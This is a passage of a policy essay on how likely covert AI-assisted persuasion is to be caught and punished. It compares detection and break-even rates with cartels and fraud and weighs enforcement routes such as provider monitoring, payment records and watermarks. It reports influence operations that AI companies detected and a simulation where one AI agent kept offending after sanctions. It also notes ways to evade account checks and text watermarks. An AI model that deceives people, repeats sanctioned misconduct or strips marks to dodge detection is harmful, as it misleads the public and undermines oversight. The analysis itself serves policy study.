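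The forum's moderators asked the university to block publication of the paper. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the university's reply that this would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers then decided on their own not to publish, but their draft remained available because Retraction Watch had saved a copy.

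Researchers are unusual among covert persuaders because they gain nothing unless they eventually publish what they did, whereas a marketer can profit from a secret campaign indefinitely. Outsiders may be very unlikely to expose a covert experiment, but if it goes to plan, the researchers will almost certainly reveal it themselves. A mild penalty is therefore enough to deter them.

If the Zurich affair frightened researchers, they seem to have changed their methods more than their subject. Velez and colleagues tested their secretly persuasive chatbot only on people who had signed up to use it, after the ethics boards of Yale and Columbia had reviewed the plan. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tested chatbots with hidden incentives, also with an ethics board's approval, and told every participant about the deception at the end. Jaidka and Ahmed studied comments that the Zurich accounts had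 already posted. Abandoned proposals leave no record, so we don't know how much research was deterred. Insisting on consent has probably meant losing some knowledge, because paid volunteers may not behave like unsuspecting forum users, but society gave up little.

Meanwhile, companies went on manipulating Reddit. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, found sellers of peptides flooding a forum on "biohacking" with posts so that AI tools would pick up their products. A forum can hold both researchers and sellers, so these bad actors were carrying on rather than filling a gap the researchers had left.

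One marketing firm did suffer a penalty. OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking how often AI tools mention a brand, built four Reddit communities, faked the engagement in them for 60 days, and then published its method and results. According to the firm's own account, *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), Reddit removed all four communities, along with 240 posts. It is unclear whether Reddit learned of the scheme from the article. But the Zurich team and OtterlyAI both disclosed what they had done, and other operators may well conclude that disclosing it was the mistake.

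### Firms that obey without much enforcement

Many companies seem to obey rules that regulators barely enforce, which is a problem for the selection argument. The economist Winston Harrington noted in 1988 that American regulators seldom inspected polluting plants and rarely fined the violators they found, yet the plants appeared to comply most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox.

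Harrington explained how a regulator could get such a result by dividing plants into two groups. Plants with a bad record get frequent inspections and heavier penalties, but can return to lenient treatment by complying. A plant in the strict group may comply even if the expected fine is smaller than the cost of complying, because doing so lets it leave the group. This works only if the regulator catches enough violators to fill the strict group. With a 0.1% chance of being caught each year, a covert operator would work for 1,000 years on average before entering that group.

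Other economists doubt that there is much of a paradox. In a 2006 study of Norwegian enforcement records, Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle found that minor violations were common. Serious ones were rarer, but for those the regulator could threaten much harsher measures than the fines it seldom imposed. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward estimated that one additional fine cut statewide violations by about two thirds in the following year. Mills that react so strongly to a neighbour's fine are not obeying out of conscience. Compliance figures also rest largely on plants' own reports, so some of the apparent obedience may be undetected cheating.

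The paradox is therefore poor evidence that companies will obey a law on covert persuasion without enforcement. It better supports the claim that a little visible enforcement has a large effect on offenders who have permits, known addresses and repeated dealings with the same regulators.

### Legitimacy and the law as a statement

People also obey laws because they think they should. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that compliance depends more on whether people think an authority is entitled to make rules than on the risk of punishment. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. This sense of legitimacy depends mainly on fair procedure, meaning that authorities listen to people, treat them alike and explain their decisions.

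Much of this research relies on surveys, and people who respect the police may be more law-abiding to begin with. But if Tyler is even partly right, an unenforced ban could stop many ordinary businesses, campaign volunteers and students from trying covert AI persuasion. Even if only scrupulous people obey, they may be most of the people who would otherwise have done it. Legitimacy also makes the public more willing to report offenders.

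The political advertising rules did badly by this measure, since the two largest sellers called them unworkable or too complex and left the market. On 4 November 2026 the EU commissioner Michael McGrath met companies and other interested groups to discuss legal clarity and easier compliance, according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026). Tyler would recommend giving the people who must follow a rule a say in it, but this meeting came a year late.

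A law can also change behaviour by declaring an act wrong. If secretly sponsored chatbots are banned, an employee who objects to one can tell her manager that it is illegal, and the company's lawyers, insurers and business partners have a reason to take her side. Reddit's moderators could complain to the University of Zurich partly because the researchers had broken written rules, and the researchers apologised for breaking them.

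The deterrent effect may fade if offenders are never punished. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised that the risk of being caught was still low. A ban on covert persuasion could follow the same course. In its first year, cautious and conscientious actors would both comply, but the cautious ones would have less reason to continue once they noticed that nobody had been fined.

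### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can also weaken the sense of obligation it is supposed to support. In the Israeli day-care experiment, parents kept arriving late even after the centres abolished the fine, and their earlier reluctance to impose on the teachers seems not to have returned.

In the formula, the fine raises the expected penalty, *pf*, but lowers *c*, the actor's reluctance to deceive. Suppose a marketing manager could earn €4,000 from a covert campaign but does not run it, because her reluctance to deceive people is worth €5,000 to her. Then a law introduces a €20,000 fine, which she has a 0.5% chance of paying, for an expected cost of €100. If she starts to treat deception as a business risk and her reluctance halves to €2,500, her total cost falls to €2,600. That is less than the €4,000 she would earn, so she runs a campaign she would have refused without the law.

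This danger is greatest for small, routine fines on conduct that many people regard as trivial, such as an unlabelled sponsorship. It is probably small for a court-enforced ban with public findings of deception, which nobody would mistake for a fee. Parents also paid their fines regularly, while a covert persuader would almost never be fined and so would rarely be reminded of the price. Tyler adds that punishment need not undermine people's values if the authorities are fair. In one policing study, officers trained to treat people fairly patrolled high-crime areas intensively, and crime fell while the police gained legitimacy.

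### Why binding large companies still matters

The selection argument is based on the number of operators, but a few operators reach far more people than the rest. Suppose one large, scrupulous company joins the 100 operators in the example. It reaches a million people through its chatbot and, like the other scrupulous operators, does one unit of harm per 1,000 people. Total harm before the ban is then 1,280 units, 1,000 of them from the company. If the company and the 70 other scrupulous operators obey, and nobody replaces them, the total falls to 210, a drop of 84%. The remaining operators are just as bad as before, but most of the harm came from the company.

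Replacing such a company would also be difficult. Fake accounts can join a public forum, but they cannot take over a chatbot's private conversations with its users. A rival chatbot could do so if customers switched to it, but it would probably belong to another large company with a legal department and a reputation to protect.

The harm one such company could do is uncertain. Velez and colleagues estimated a shift of one percentage point, but the true effect could be zero. If the estimate is right, an assistant with 20 million voters among its users could shift 200,000 of them on an issue, which few fake-account networks could match.

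A ban that has little effect on anonymous operators may therefore be worth having if it keeps a handful of large AI companies compliant. The companies would have to believe they could be penalized for breaking it, whereas the politicians who kept advertising on Facebook had already learned that they faced no penalty.

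## What detection rate would make a sanction deter?

The rate depends on what the operator could gain and lose. A company that would gain €1 million from covert persuasion and could lose €35 million should be deterred by a sanction probability of about 3%, while a marketer with few assets may need to face 40%. No rate will deter a foreign intelligence service that never pays. These percentages are calculated from gains and losses, and studies of how people respond to risk partly contradict them. Some studies suggest that offenders ignore any risk below about 30%. Others suggest that people exaggerate small risks, in which case a probability below 1% might deter a company.

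### Break-even rates for five kinds of operator

The break-even detection rate is the sanction probability above which the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. Despite its name, it covers every step from noticing the manipulation to collecting the penalty. If an operator loses *L* when punished but keeps his gain *g*, the rate is *g*/*L*. *L* is everything he actually loses, including clients and reputation, and may be much less than the fine a regulator announces.

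The amounts in the table are assumptions, and each row varies the gain.

| Operator | Assumed loss if punished | Small gain | Medium gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with €400 million turnover | €35 million | 0.6% (€200,000) | 2.9% (€1 million) | 14% (€5 million) |
| Marketer with fake accounts | €50,000, all he owns | 10% (€5,000) | 40% (€20,000) | None (€60,000) |
| Domestic political consultant | €300,000 in fines, legal costs and lost clients | 3.3% (€10,000) | 17% (€50,000) | 50% (€150,000) |
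| University researcher | €200,000 in future earnings | 2.5% (€5,000) | 10% (€20,000) | 25% (€50,000) |
| Foreign state or its contractor | Almost nothing | None | None | None |

"None" means that the operator stands to gain more than he could lose, so even certain punishment would not deter him.

The company's rates assume it pays the AI Act's maximum fine for manipulation. If the regulator imposed a tenth of that, the rate for a €1 million gain would rise from 2.9% to 29%. Smaller companies are also harder to deter than the table suggests, because their fine can't exceed 7% of annual turnover. Their break-even rate is the gain as a share of turnover, divided by 7%. A small company that earns an extra 1% of its turnover from hidden sponsorship breaks even at a 14% chance of the maximum fine. The fine alone wouldn't deter one that earns an extra 7%, even if it were certain to be caught. The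 same formula applies to companies with more than €500 million in turnover, since 7% of their turnover is more than €35 million.

Confiscating the gain makes little difference to a company but a lot to someone with few assets. The break-even rate becomes *g*/(*g* + *L*), which for the marketer with a €20,000 gain is 29% instead of 40%. The marketer who gains €60,000 now also has a break-even rate, which is 55%. This works only if the authorities seize the money before he spends or hides it.

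The client's gain is harder to value than the consultant's fee. If a candidate wants a seat in parliament more than he wants to keep €300,000, a fine of that size will not deter him. The threat of losing the seat might deter him, if a court could take it away.

### How often the authorities catch cartels

Companies that secretly agree to fix prices (cartels) are a useful comparison for companies that hide sponsorship, because both have a registered address, legal advice and a financial motive. *Challenges and Pitfalls in Cartel Policy and Fining* (Boyer, Faye and Kotchoni, 2017) discusses two estimates of the chance that the authorities catch a cartel in a given year. The economists Bryant and Eckard estimated 13% to 17% from 184 American convictions between 1961 and 1988, using a model in which cartels start and end at random. Combe and two colleagues applied a version of the model to 86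 European convictions and estimated about 13%.

Both estimates are based on cartels that the authorities caught, so they describe the kind of cartel that can be caught. Boyer and colleagues think the detection rate for all cartels is probably lower.

An annual detection rate also has to be compared with an annual gain. If the chance of being caught is α each year, the chance of being caught within *N* years is 1 − (1 − α)^*N*. At 13% a year, a cartel that lasts five years has a 50% chance of being caught. If it earns €10 million a year, dividing its total gain of €50 million by 50% gives a deterrent fine of about €100 million. Boyer and colleagues call it a coarse mistake to divide the same €50 million by the one-year rate of 13%, which gives €385 million.

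A biased chatbot could earn a company €1 million a year for five years, and the company would pay a single €35 million fine if caught. The break-even detection rate is 14% for the whole campaign, or about 3% a year.

### Whether cartel fines are high enough

Economists disagree about whether cartel fines deter even at these detection rates. In a working paper updated in 2012, Lande and Connor added up two decades of American sanctions against cartels, including fines, restitution, private damages and an estimated value for time in prison. The total was 9% to 21% of what was needed to deter cartels, so they recommended sanctions about five times as high.

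European studies conflict. Combe and Monnier examined 64 cartels and concluded that the European Commission's fines were too low. Boyer and two other economists reanalysed the same 64 cartels and found that the fines were, on average, above the deterrent level. A later study of 138 firms found that between 30% and 80% of the fines were above that level, depending on the assumptions used.

Much of the dispute is about how much cartels gain. Connor and Lande calculated from earlier studies that cartels raise prices by 31% to 49% on average. Boyer and Kotchoni corrected a similar set of estimates for outliers and other biases, and arrived at about 16%. Suppose the Commission fines a five-year cartel 30% of its sales for each year, the top of its basic scale. With a 16% price rise, the extra income is about 14% of sales and the break-even rate is 46%, just below the 50% chance of being caught.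 With a 31% price rise, the break-even rate is 79%. With a 49% price rise, the cartel gains more than the fine and no detection rate is high enough. (This leaves out the sales that higher prices lose and the extra 15% to 25% that the Commission can add.)

The gain from covert persuasion is even less certain. A company may not know how many customers its chatbot swayed, and a regulator will have more trouble estimating the number.

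Cartels are also vulnerable to betrayal by their members, a risk that someone running a thousand fake accounts alone doesn't face. Each member can profit by secretly undercutting the others, so in the model that Boyer and colleagues describe, a somewhat smaller fine is enough to break up the agreement. A member can also confess in return for leniency, and many competition authorities rely on such confessions to discover cartels.

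### How often corporate fraud comes to light

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud stays hidden by studying the clients of Arthur Andersen, a large American accounting firm that collapsed after the 2001 scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, and investors and journalists searched their accounts for another Enron. Dyck and colleagues assumed that these companies had committed no more fraud than others before the collapse, which fits earlier research on the firm's audits. If the extra scrutiny exposed old frauds among them at three times the rate among other companies, then ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of frauds.

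The study's best estimate of the detection rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Other measures of misconduct gave figures from 29% to 52%. All of these are upper limits, because even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. "Fraud" is a loose term here, because most of the cases ended in settlements that left intent unproven.

Companies still commit securities fraud even though about a third of it is detected. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed American companies commit it in an average year, although a company loses about 25% of its share value when a fraud comes to light. One explanation is that the people who decide to commit fraud bear little of that loss, so a manager who owns few shares may break the law even when doing so is bad for the company.

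Suppose a product manager at the company in the table would earn a €50,000 bonus by adding hidden sponsorship to a chatbot, and would lose a job worth €200,000 to her if the authorities found out. Her break-even detection rate is 25%, while the company's is 2.9%. A fine on the company will deter her only if her superiors know what she is doing or have made her responsible for it.

Accounting fraud is also easier to find than covert persuasion. A listed company must publish accounts, and auditors, short-sellers and shareholders' lawyers all have a reason to read them. Nobody has a comparable reason to read a chatbot's private conversations.

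### Evidence for a minimum level of risk

The arithmetic implies that a small increase in the chance of a sanction always deters somebody, because some operator is always close to his break-even rate. The main evidence against this comes from interviews with serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix. *Re-Examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory* (Loughran, Pogarsky and colleagues, 2012) compared how likely they thought they were to be caught with how much crime they reported.

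A straight-line model showed a moderate deterrent effect. When the researchers instead fitted a curve without assuming its shape, perceived risk made no difference to offending until it reached somewhere between 30% and 40%. Above that, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and much faster among those who put the risk above 90%. In their later bulletin on the same interviews, Loughran and colleagues suggest that offenders do not find a threat credible until the perceived risk passes the threshold.

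If covert persuaders responded in this way, raising their perceived risk from 0.1% to 20% would not deter any more of them, even though 20% is well above the company's break-even rate of 2.9%.

An older study places the threshold lower. In *Deterrence and the tipping effect*, Brown (1981) compared crime with police clearance rates across Virginia's cities and counties and found a single tipping point at a relatively low clearance rate. But police solve ordinary crimes far more often than anyone traces covert manipulation, so even this threshold is probably well above the risk of detection that most operators face.

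Studies that compare places are also open to doubt. *Certainty of Arrest and Crime Rates for Major Felonies* criticises the theory and methods of Tittle and Rowe's 1974 study of arrests and felonies in Florida, although its own analysis of the state's cities and counties also generally supports deterrence. Any such comparison has the same weakness as the early studies of American states, which is that crime also affects punishment.

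### Why the 30% threshold may not carry over

The young offenders were very different from a marketing firm. They were 16 on average when the study began, 84% were male, and nearly all had committed a felony. Teenagers can reason about risk roughly as well as adults, but they control their impulses less well. A firm that plans a campaign over several months has time to ask a lawyer.

Experience may also explain part of the flat stretch below 30%. Young people on probation reported 8.3 offences a year and had 0.63 new arrests, or about one arrest per 13 offences. Those sent to institutions had about one per nine. An offender who knew his own record could therefore put the risk at around 10%, and the most frequent offenders did perceive the least risk. They may be people who would offend at almost any risk, and we can learn little from their answers about how a cautious newcomer would respond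 to the same perceived risk.

The threshold could be a break-even rate. If getting arrested seems about three times as bad to a teenager as the crime seems good, he should stop offending when the risk passes about a third. A company that could lose 35 times what it gains would then have a threshold of about 3%. The interviews can't confirm this explanation because they didn't measure how much the teenagers valued the crimes or minded the arrests.

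Other research also suggests that the response to a sanction depends on what people have to lose. In Milwaukee, arrest for domestic violence seemed to deter men who were married and employed, while unmarried and unemployed men became more violent afterwards. The interviews also suggest that an arrest for one type of crime raises the perceived risk of that type only. If operators think the same way, a heavy fine for a fake robocall will barely worry a company with a biased chatbot.

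The relationship between detection and deterrence may be weak at any detection rate. According to NSI, the criminologist Raymond Paternoster rates the link between perceived risk and crime as modest to negligible.

### Do people exaggerate small risks?

Durlauf and Nagin are more hopeful about low probabilities. In their model, if the perceived chance of punishment rises by half as much as the true one, the deterrent effect is half as large. Experiments on gambling suggest that many people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, so a graph of perceived against true probability is steepest near 0% and 100%. A small increase from almost nothing could therefore have a large effect. Mapping Ignorance notes that this could explain why hot-spots policing and publicity about enforcement work as well as they sometimes do.

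A formula that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 gives an idea of the size of the effect. They fitted it to people's choices between gambles, and it converts a true probability *p* into the weight that people give it:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, they estimated γ at 0.69. At that value, people treat a 0.1% chance as if it were 0.8%, a 1% chance as if it were 4%, and a 10% chance as if it were 17%. A true chance of about 0.6% would therefore deter the company with a 2.9% break-even rate. This weighting doesn't help deter the marketer with a 40% break-even rate, because people treat a 40% chance as about 39%.

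There is little evidence that offenders think like this. Durlauf and Nagin cite an experiment with electric shocks that shows the pattern for unpleasant outcomes, but they know of no research on people who are close to committing a crime. Pickett, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *Prospect Theory and Criminal Choice*, tested the idea by asking three groups of people about hypothetical crimes. The results supported the ordinary expected-cost model but not their predictions about exaggerated small risks. Prisoners may differ from these groups, since Pachur, Hanoch and Gummerum (2010), in *Prospects behind bars*, found that they took more risks than other people in some lotteries.

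### Reading about a risk and living with it

Whether people exaggerate a small risk seems to depend on how they learn about it. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) cites a well-known experiment in which participants knew the risk only from a written description, and 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, so those who chose the certain loss gave the rare one too much weight.

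People who make the same choice repeatedly tend to give rare outcomes too little weight. In one experiment, participants chose between a certain 2 points and a gamble that paid 101 points 1% of the time and 1 point otherwise. At first, 55% chose the gamble. After they began to see the result of each choice, only 41% did, although they already knew the odds. Erev and Marx explain this by assuming that people rely on a handful of similar past experiences. If each campaign carries a 1% risk of punishment, someone who recalls five past campaigns has a 95% chance of remembering no punishment.

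Mild, frequent penalties therefore tend to work better than severe penalties that people almost never face. Erev and Marx describe an experiment in university exams, where supervisors usually prepared a seating map as possible evidence for severe punishment later. Cheating fell when supervisors delayed making the map and instead moved students who seemed to be looking around to the front row, which took each student about a minute. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment* reports a similar laboratory result, in which people avoided the punished choice more when punishment was mild but frequent than when it was severe but rare.

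Not knowing the risk can also deter. When the young offenders thought the risk of being caught for stealing or other crimes for money was fairly low, it deterred them more if they were unsure how high it was. So a newcomer who can't tell whether the chance of a sanction is 0.1% or 10% may be more cautious than a veteran who is confident that it is 1%.

These findings apply differently to each operator. A company's board knows about the AI Act's fines mainly from lawyers and news reports, so it is the most likely to overestimate a small risk. A marketer who has sold fake comments every week for three years knows the risk from experience and will probably treat a 1% detection rate as zero. The consultant falls in between, because he works on only a few elections and may remember Steve Kramer's prosecution.

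### A range for each kind of operator

The ranges below are judgements based on the break-even rates and the evidence on perception. They are for the true probability of a sanction, and assume that the operator has some idea of what it is.

| Operator | Sanction probability likely to deter | What decides where in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a known name | 1% to 25% a year | Size of the fine actually paid, and who takes the decision |
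| University researcher | 3% to 25% per project | Value of the publication, and how strictly the employer reacts |
| Domestic political operative | 15% to 40% per campaign | Whether he has other clients to lose, and how much winning matters |
| Marketer with fake accounts | 30% to 50% per campaign, if at all | Whether his assets exceed his gain |
| Foreign state or its contractor | None | Whether it has property or customers within reach |

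A detection rate near 1% should deter a company whose possible penalty is about 100 times its gain, if its board makes the decision. I would not rely on the 0.6% that the Tversky and Kahneman formula gives, because it assumes people exaggerate small risks, and Pickett and colleagues found no sign of this. The top of the range applies when a manager who risks only her own job makes the decision, or when regulators settle for about a tenth of the maximum fine.

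The political operative's range runs from near the break-even rate for a €50,000 fee to the young offenders' threshold. A lower rate could deter a consultant who takes a small fee and has a long list of respectable clients. Even a 40% rate may not deter a party worker who expects a government job after a victory.

The threshold evidence fits the marketer best, because he resembles the experienced offenders who had stopped paying attention to low risks. His break-even rate for a medium gain is also about 40%. For very small gains it is 10%, but after years without trouble he would probably ignore a risk that low.

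The researchers' range looks similar to the company's, but researchers who publish reveal their own experiments, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the university will punish them.

In the earlier illustration, the company's chance of a sanction was about 1.9% and the fake-account network's was 0.15%. The company's chance is already near the bottom of its range, so a few successful cases could make a real difference to companies like it. The network's chance would have to rise 200-fold to reach the bottom of the marketer's range.

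## How could the chance of being caught be raised?

Improving one step of enforcement at a time will not make a penalty matter to someone who runs fake accounts. In the earlier illustration, a network of fake accounts had a 0.15% chance of a sanction. If investigators traced every network, the chance would rise only to 6.25%, because reaching the operator, taking up the case, winning it and collecting the fine would each still succeed half the time. To get to 30%, the bottom of the marketer's range, all eight steps would have to succeed about 86% of the time. The more promising proposals therefore skip several steps, either by getting evidence from somebody who already knows who the operator is or by penalising a company that investigators don't have to look for.

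### What AI companies can see

An AI company can read what its customers ask for, so it may notice a campaign before any target does. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, quotes Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as saying that it may see an operation "while the operation is still being built". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its influence cases show how far a company can trace an operation using customer records.

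| Campaign | Scale | Whom Anthropic linked it to |
|---|---|---|
| Swaying voters in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul |
| Attacking the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Government officials of the United Arab Emirates |
| Iranian "soft war" propaganda | Plans for up to 20 languages | Three named Iranian state institutions |
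| Impersonating an Iranian activist | Live chats with his contacts | An Iranian opposition group, four of whose media staff took part |
| Invented news in Bengali | At least 1,500 headlines | One person in a district of Bangladesh |
| Praising a Kenyan minister | Tweets in batches of 50 | Nobody |

Careless operators gave investigators much of the information they needed. The Iranians hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but then named their institutions and job roles while using Claude. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russians who used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users of China-linked accounts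 made a similar mistake by asking ChatGPT to polish work reports that described their own security precautions.

None of this gives a detection rate, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases and nobody knows how many it missed. Publishing the cases also teaches other operators to be careful, or to run a model on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models that the organisation ran itself.

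Suppose half of all fake-account networks use a commercial AI service, the provider spots 20% of those, and it can trace 60% of the ones it spots. It would then trace 6% of all networks, compared with 2.4% in the earlier illustration. If this route and the earlier one worked independently, they would together trace about 8%, and the chance of a sanction would rise from 0.15% to about 0.5%. That is a big improvement for a single measure, but the chance would still be far too low to deter the marketer.

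The provider's findings also have to reach someone who can impose a penalty. Anthropic bans the accounts and passes information to the authorities when it considers this appropriate. A legal duty to report large covert campaigns would make such reports routine, and the Istanbul company would be a good first case because it is a named business with customers. But courts would want stronger proof than analysts do. In one investigation, OpenAI found that an account had shared images with an earlier China-linked operation, but judged this insufficient to prove a connection.

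Reporting would seriously harm privacy, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and politics. Governments could also use it against their critics. One network in the table belongs to the Iranian opposition, and a duty to report every covert campaign to the government it targeted would have given the Iranian government the names of the network's members. A safer rule would cover only large-scale coordinated deception and require a court order before a company hands over a name.

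Companies can also publicise what they find without involving a court, but this can hurt bystanders. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that some researchers say the institute falsely presented them as affiliates. The publicity could have damaged their reputations.

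### Records of who paid

Tax offices seldom depend on employees to declare their salaries honestly, because employers report them too. Cash tips are much easier to hide because nobody else reports them. The money behind covert persuasion is currently more like cash tips, but some of it passes through a second party who could report it.

A regulator could detect some hidden sponsorship by comparing disclosures from both sides. Companies would have to list the AI services they pay for recommendations, and those services would have to list their sponsors. If a chatbot company left out a sponsor, its list would not match the sponsor's. The regulator could then find the breach without any user noticing a biased conversation, and would already know which two companies were involved. Both companies could lie, but each would then depend on the other's silence. The rule would miss a company whose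 chatbot secretly favours its own products, because no payment changes hands.

Firms that sell covert persuasion must find customers, which makes them easier to approach than the people who use their services. The Istanbul company marketed its platform as "military-grade" and tried to win a contract from Malaysia's communications regulator. OpenAI found an account linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, translating a list of services for unnamed clients. The most ambitious project it discussed had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Regulators could pose as clients, as researchers did when they bought pirated software to find the sellers' banks. At ten euros for 200 fake comments, €10,000 would pay for 1,000 test purchases. Each purchase would reveal which accounts post the comments and where the payment goes.

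Test purchases barely intrude on honest people's privacy, because they involve only people who sell fake engagement. A general duty on banks to report payments for political messages would be much more intrusive, since it would also expose lawful donors who prefer to stay anonymous. Neither would do much against sellers who take cryptocurrency and live where the courts won't help, or against a state that pays its own staff.

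### Checking who opens an account

If platforms knew who owned each account, investigators could skip most of the work of tracing accounts. Schroeder and colleagues think stronger evidence of where accounts come from is one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive. But they warn that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would also endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers.

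Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people post anonymously after a check that they are real. A trusted organisation could do the check and issue a digital token, so that the platform learns only that the check took place. With one token per person, a marketer would need a thousand people to open a thousand accounts. He could still rent or steal tokens, so the researchers also suggest repeating the check from time to time.

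Such a system helps to punish people only if the issuer can reveal who holds a token. A court could then order the issuer to name a fraudster, but a less scrupulous government could order it to name a critic. If the issuer can't identify token holders, the system still blocks fake accounts but leaves their operators unknown. This version is probably better for ordinary users, because it provides most of the benefit with less risk.

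Anonymity is harder to justify for bulk activity, so a platform could ask for a verified name only from people who buy adverts or run automated accounts in large numbers, much as Gmail does with bulk senders. But weak checks achieve little. The Iranians got past Anthropic's with foreign phone numbers, and the person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts one after another.

### Making intermediaries and deployers pay

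A regulator can also penalise an intermediary, such as a platform or telephone company, or the organisation that deploys an AI system. Both usually have an address and money, so the regulator avoids the two hardest steps, tracing the offender and collecting the fine. Lingo Telecom settled over the fake Biden calls, while Steve Kramer has paid nothing.

But a heavy penalty for every covert account that a platform misses would push it to delete honest users' accounts. Suppose the platform earns €2 a year from each account and must pay €1,000 for each covert one it leaves up. It would save money by deleting any account with more than a 0.2% chance of being covert, although as many as 499 of every 500 deleted accounts could belong to honest users. People who write like a machine or post often would be most likely to lose their accounts.

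A safer rule would penalise a platform only for failing to take specific precautions or for ignoring a clear warning. For example, Meta failed to stop the Hungarian page Kutyakalandok from repeatedly re-advertising videos that Meta had removed. A regulator could prove that kind of failure from Meta's own records without judging any individual message. Schroeder and colleagues propose excluding platforms that break such rules from app stores or advertising markets, but warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

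AI systems that act on their own also raise the question of whom to punish. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten AI agents, all running on Grok, that could punch, intimidate and steal from one another. Agents could report crimes, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. In one study, the sanctioned agent committed another crime after 18 of 21 sanctions when proof depended on chance, as it does in real courts, and after 31 of 36 when a signed record of every action provided the proof. The median gap before the next crime was one hour of game time.

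These figures mostly reflect one agent, Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. In an earlier study with the same kinds of sanction, the other agents committed 39 crimes over five runs without enforcement, 18 with ordinary enforcement and 9 with the signed record. Total crime was still higher with enforcement than without, because of Anchor.

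The experiment used one model and a few runs, and two of its three authors designed the signed-record system being tested. It provides little evidence about people, but it illustrates a practical problem. Punishing a bot is pointless if its instructions make it offend, so the penalty should fall on whoever wrote those instructions or chose to deploy it. When software blocked the criminal actions before they took effect, no crimes occurred, whatever Anchor tried.

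A final experiment supports outside checks on a platform's enforcement. The researchers made one organisation the host of the town and programmed it to cheat. It let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. Real platforms have a milder conflict of interest. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

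### Marking AI output

The EU's duty to mark AI output, which now also covers older systems, should help people and software recognise AI content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the accompanying code as voluntary. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), companies that sign it combine digitally signed metadata with other kinds of marking. This metadata is attached to a file and records its origin, with a cryptographic signature that makes tampering detectable.

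Metadata suits images and video better than text, because someone who copies a chatbot's reply into a comment box copies only the words. A text watermark usually works by slightly favouring certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern that software can find. The pattern is weak in short comments, and a rewrite by another model can remove it. As Jarovsky explains, the law requires marks to be robust and reliable only as far as is "technically feasible", taking cost into account. It also exempts AI systems that only help with standard editing. The Kenyan operator often gave Claude tweets he had already drafted and asked it to make them sound more human, and it is unclear whether the exemption would cover this.

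Operators can avoid marks by running a downloadable model, so the marks will mostly identify honest users and careless operators. Even perfect marks would raise the chance of a sanction only slightly. In the illustration, if everyone who noticed something odd about a fake-account network recognised it as covert persuasion, the chance would rise from 0.15% to 0.3%. A mark could do more if it contained a code for the customer's account, since investigators could then ask the provider for a name. But everyone who used AI to improve an anonymous post would then leave a hidden code in it that could identify them.

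### Insiders

One insider can show both who was behind a deception and that it was deliberate, as the magician did when he told reporters that Kramer had hired him to fake Biden's voice. Rewards could persuade more insiders to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

Suppose an employee who reports a covert campaign would lose a job worth €200,000 to her, and her report has a 50% chance of leading to a fine. If she receives 20% of the fine, it has to exceed €2 million to make reporting worthwhile financially. A large AI company could face such a fine, but a marketer who owns €50,000 could not pay it. A medium-sized company would need a turnover of about €67 million before the AI Act's maximum fine for breaching transparency duties reached €2 million. In small firms, protection from dismissal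 would help more than a share of the fine, because it reduces what the employee has to lose.

Offering leniency to the first member to confess helps authorities discover cartels, and it might also work against covert campaigns that involve both an advertising agency and its client. But leniency depends on participants already fearing that they will be caught. A cartel may face a 13% chance of being caught each year. With only a 0.15% chance of a sanction, the marketer would save almost nothing by confessing and would end a profitable business. Where detection is near zero, the authorities would have to pay for confessions as well as forgive the offence, so they would be paying some people who took part in the deception.

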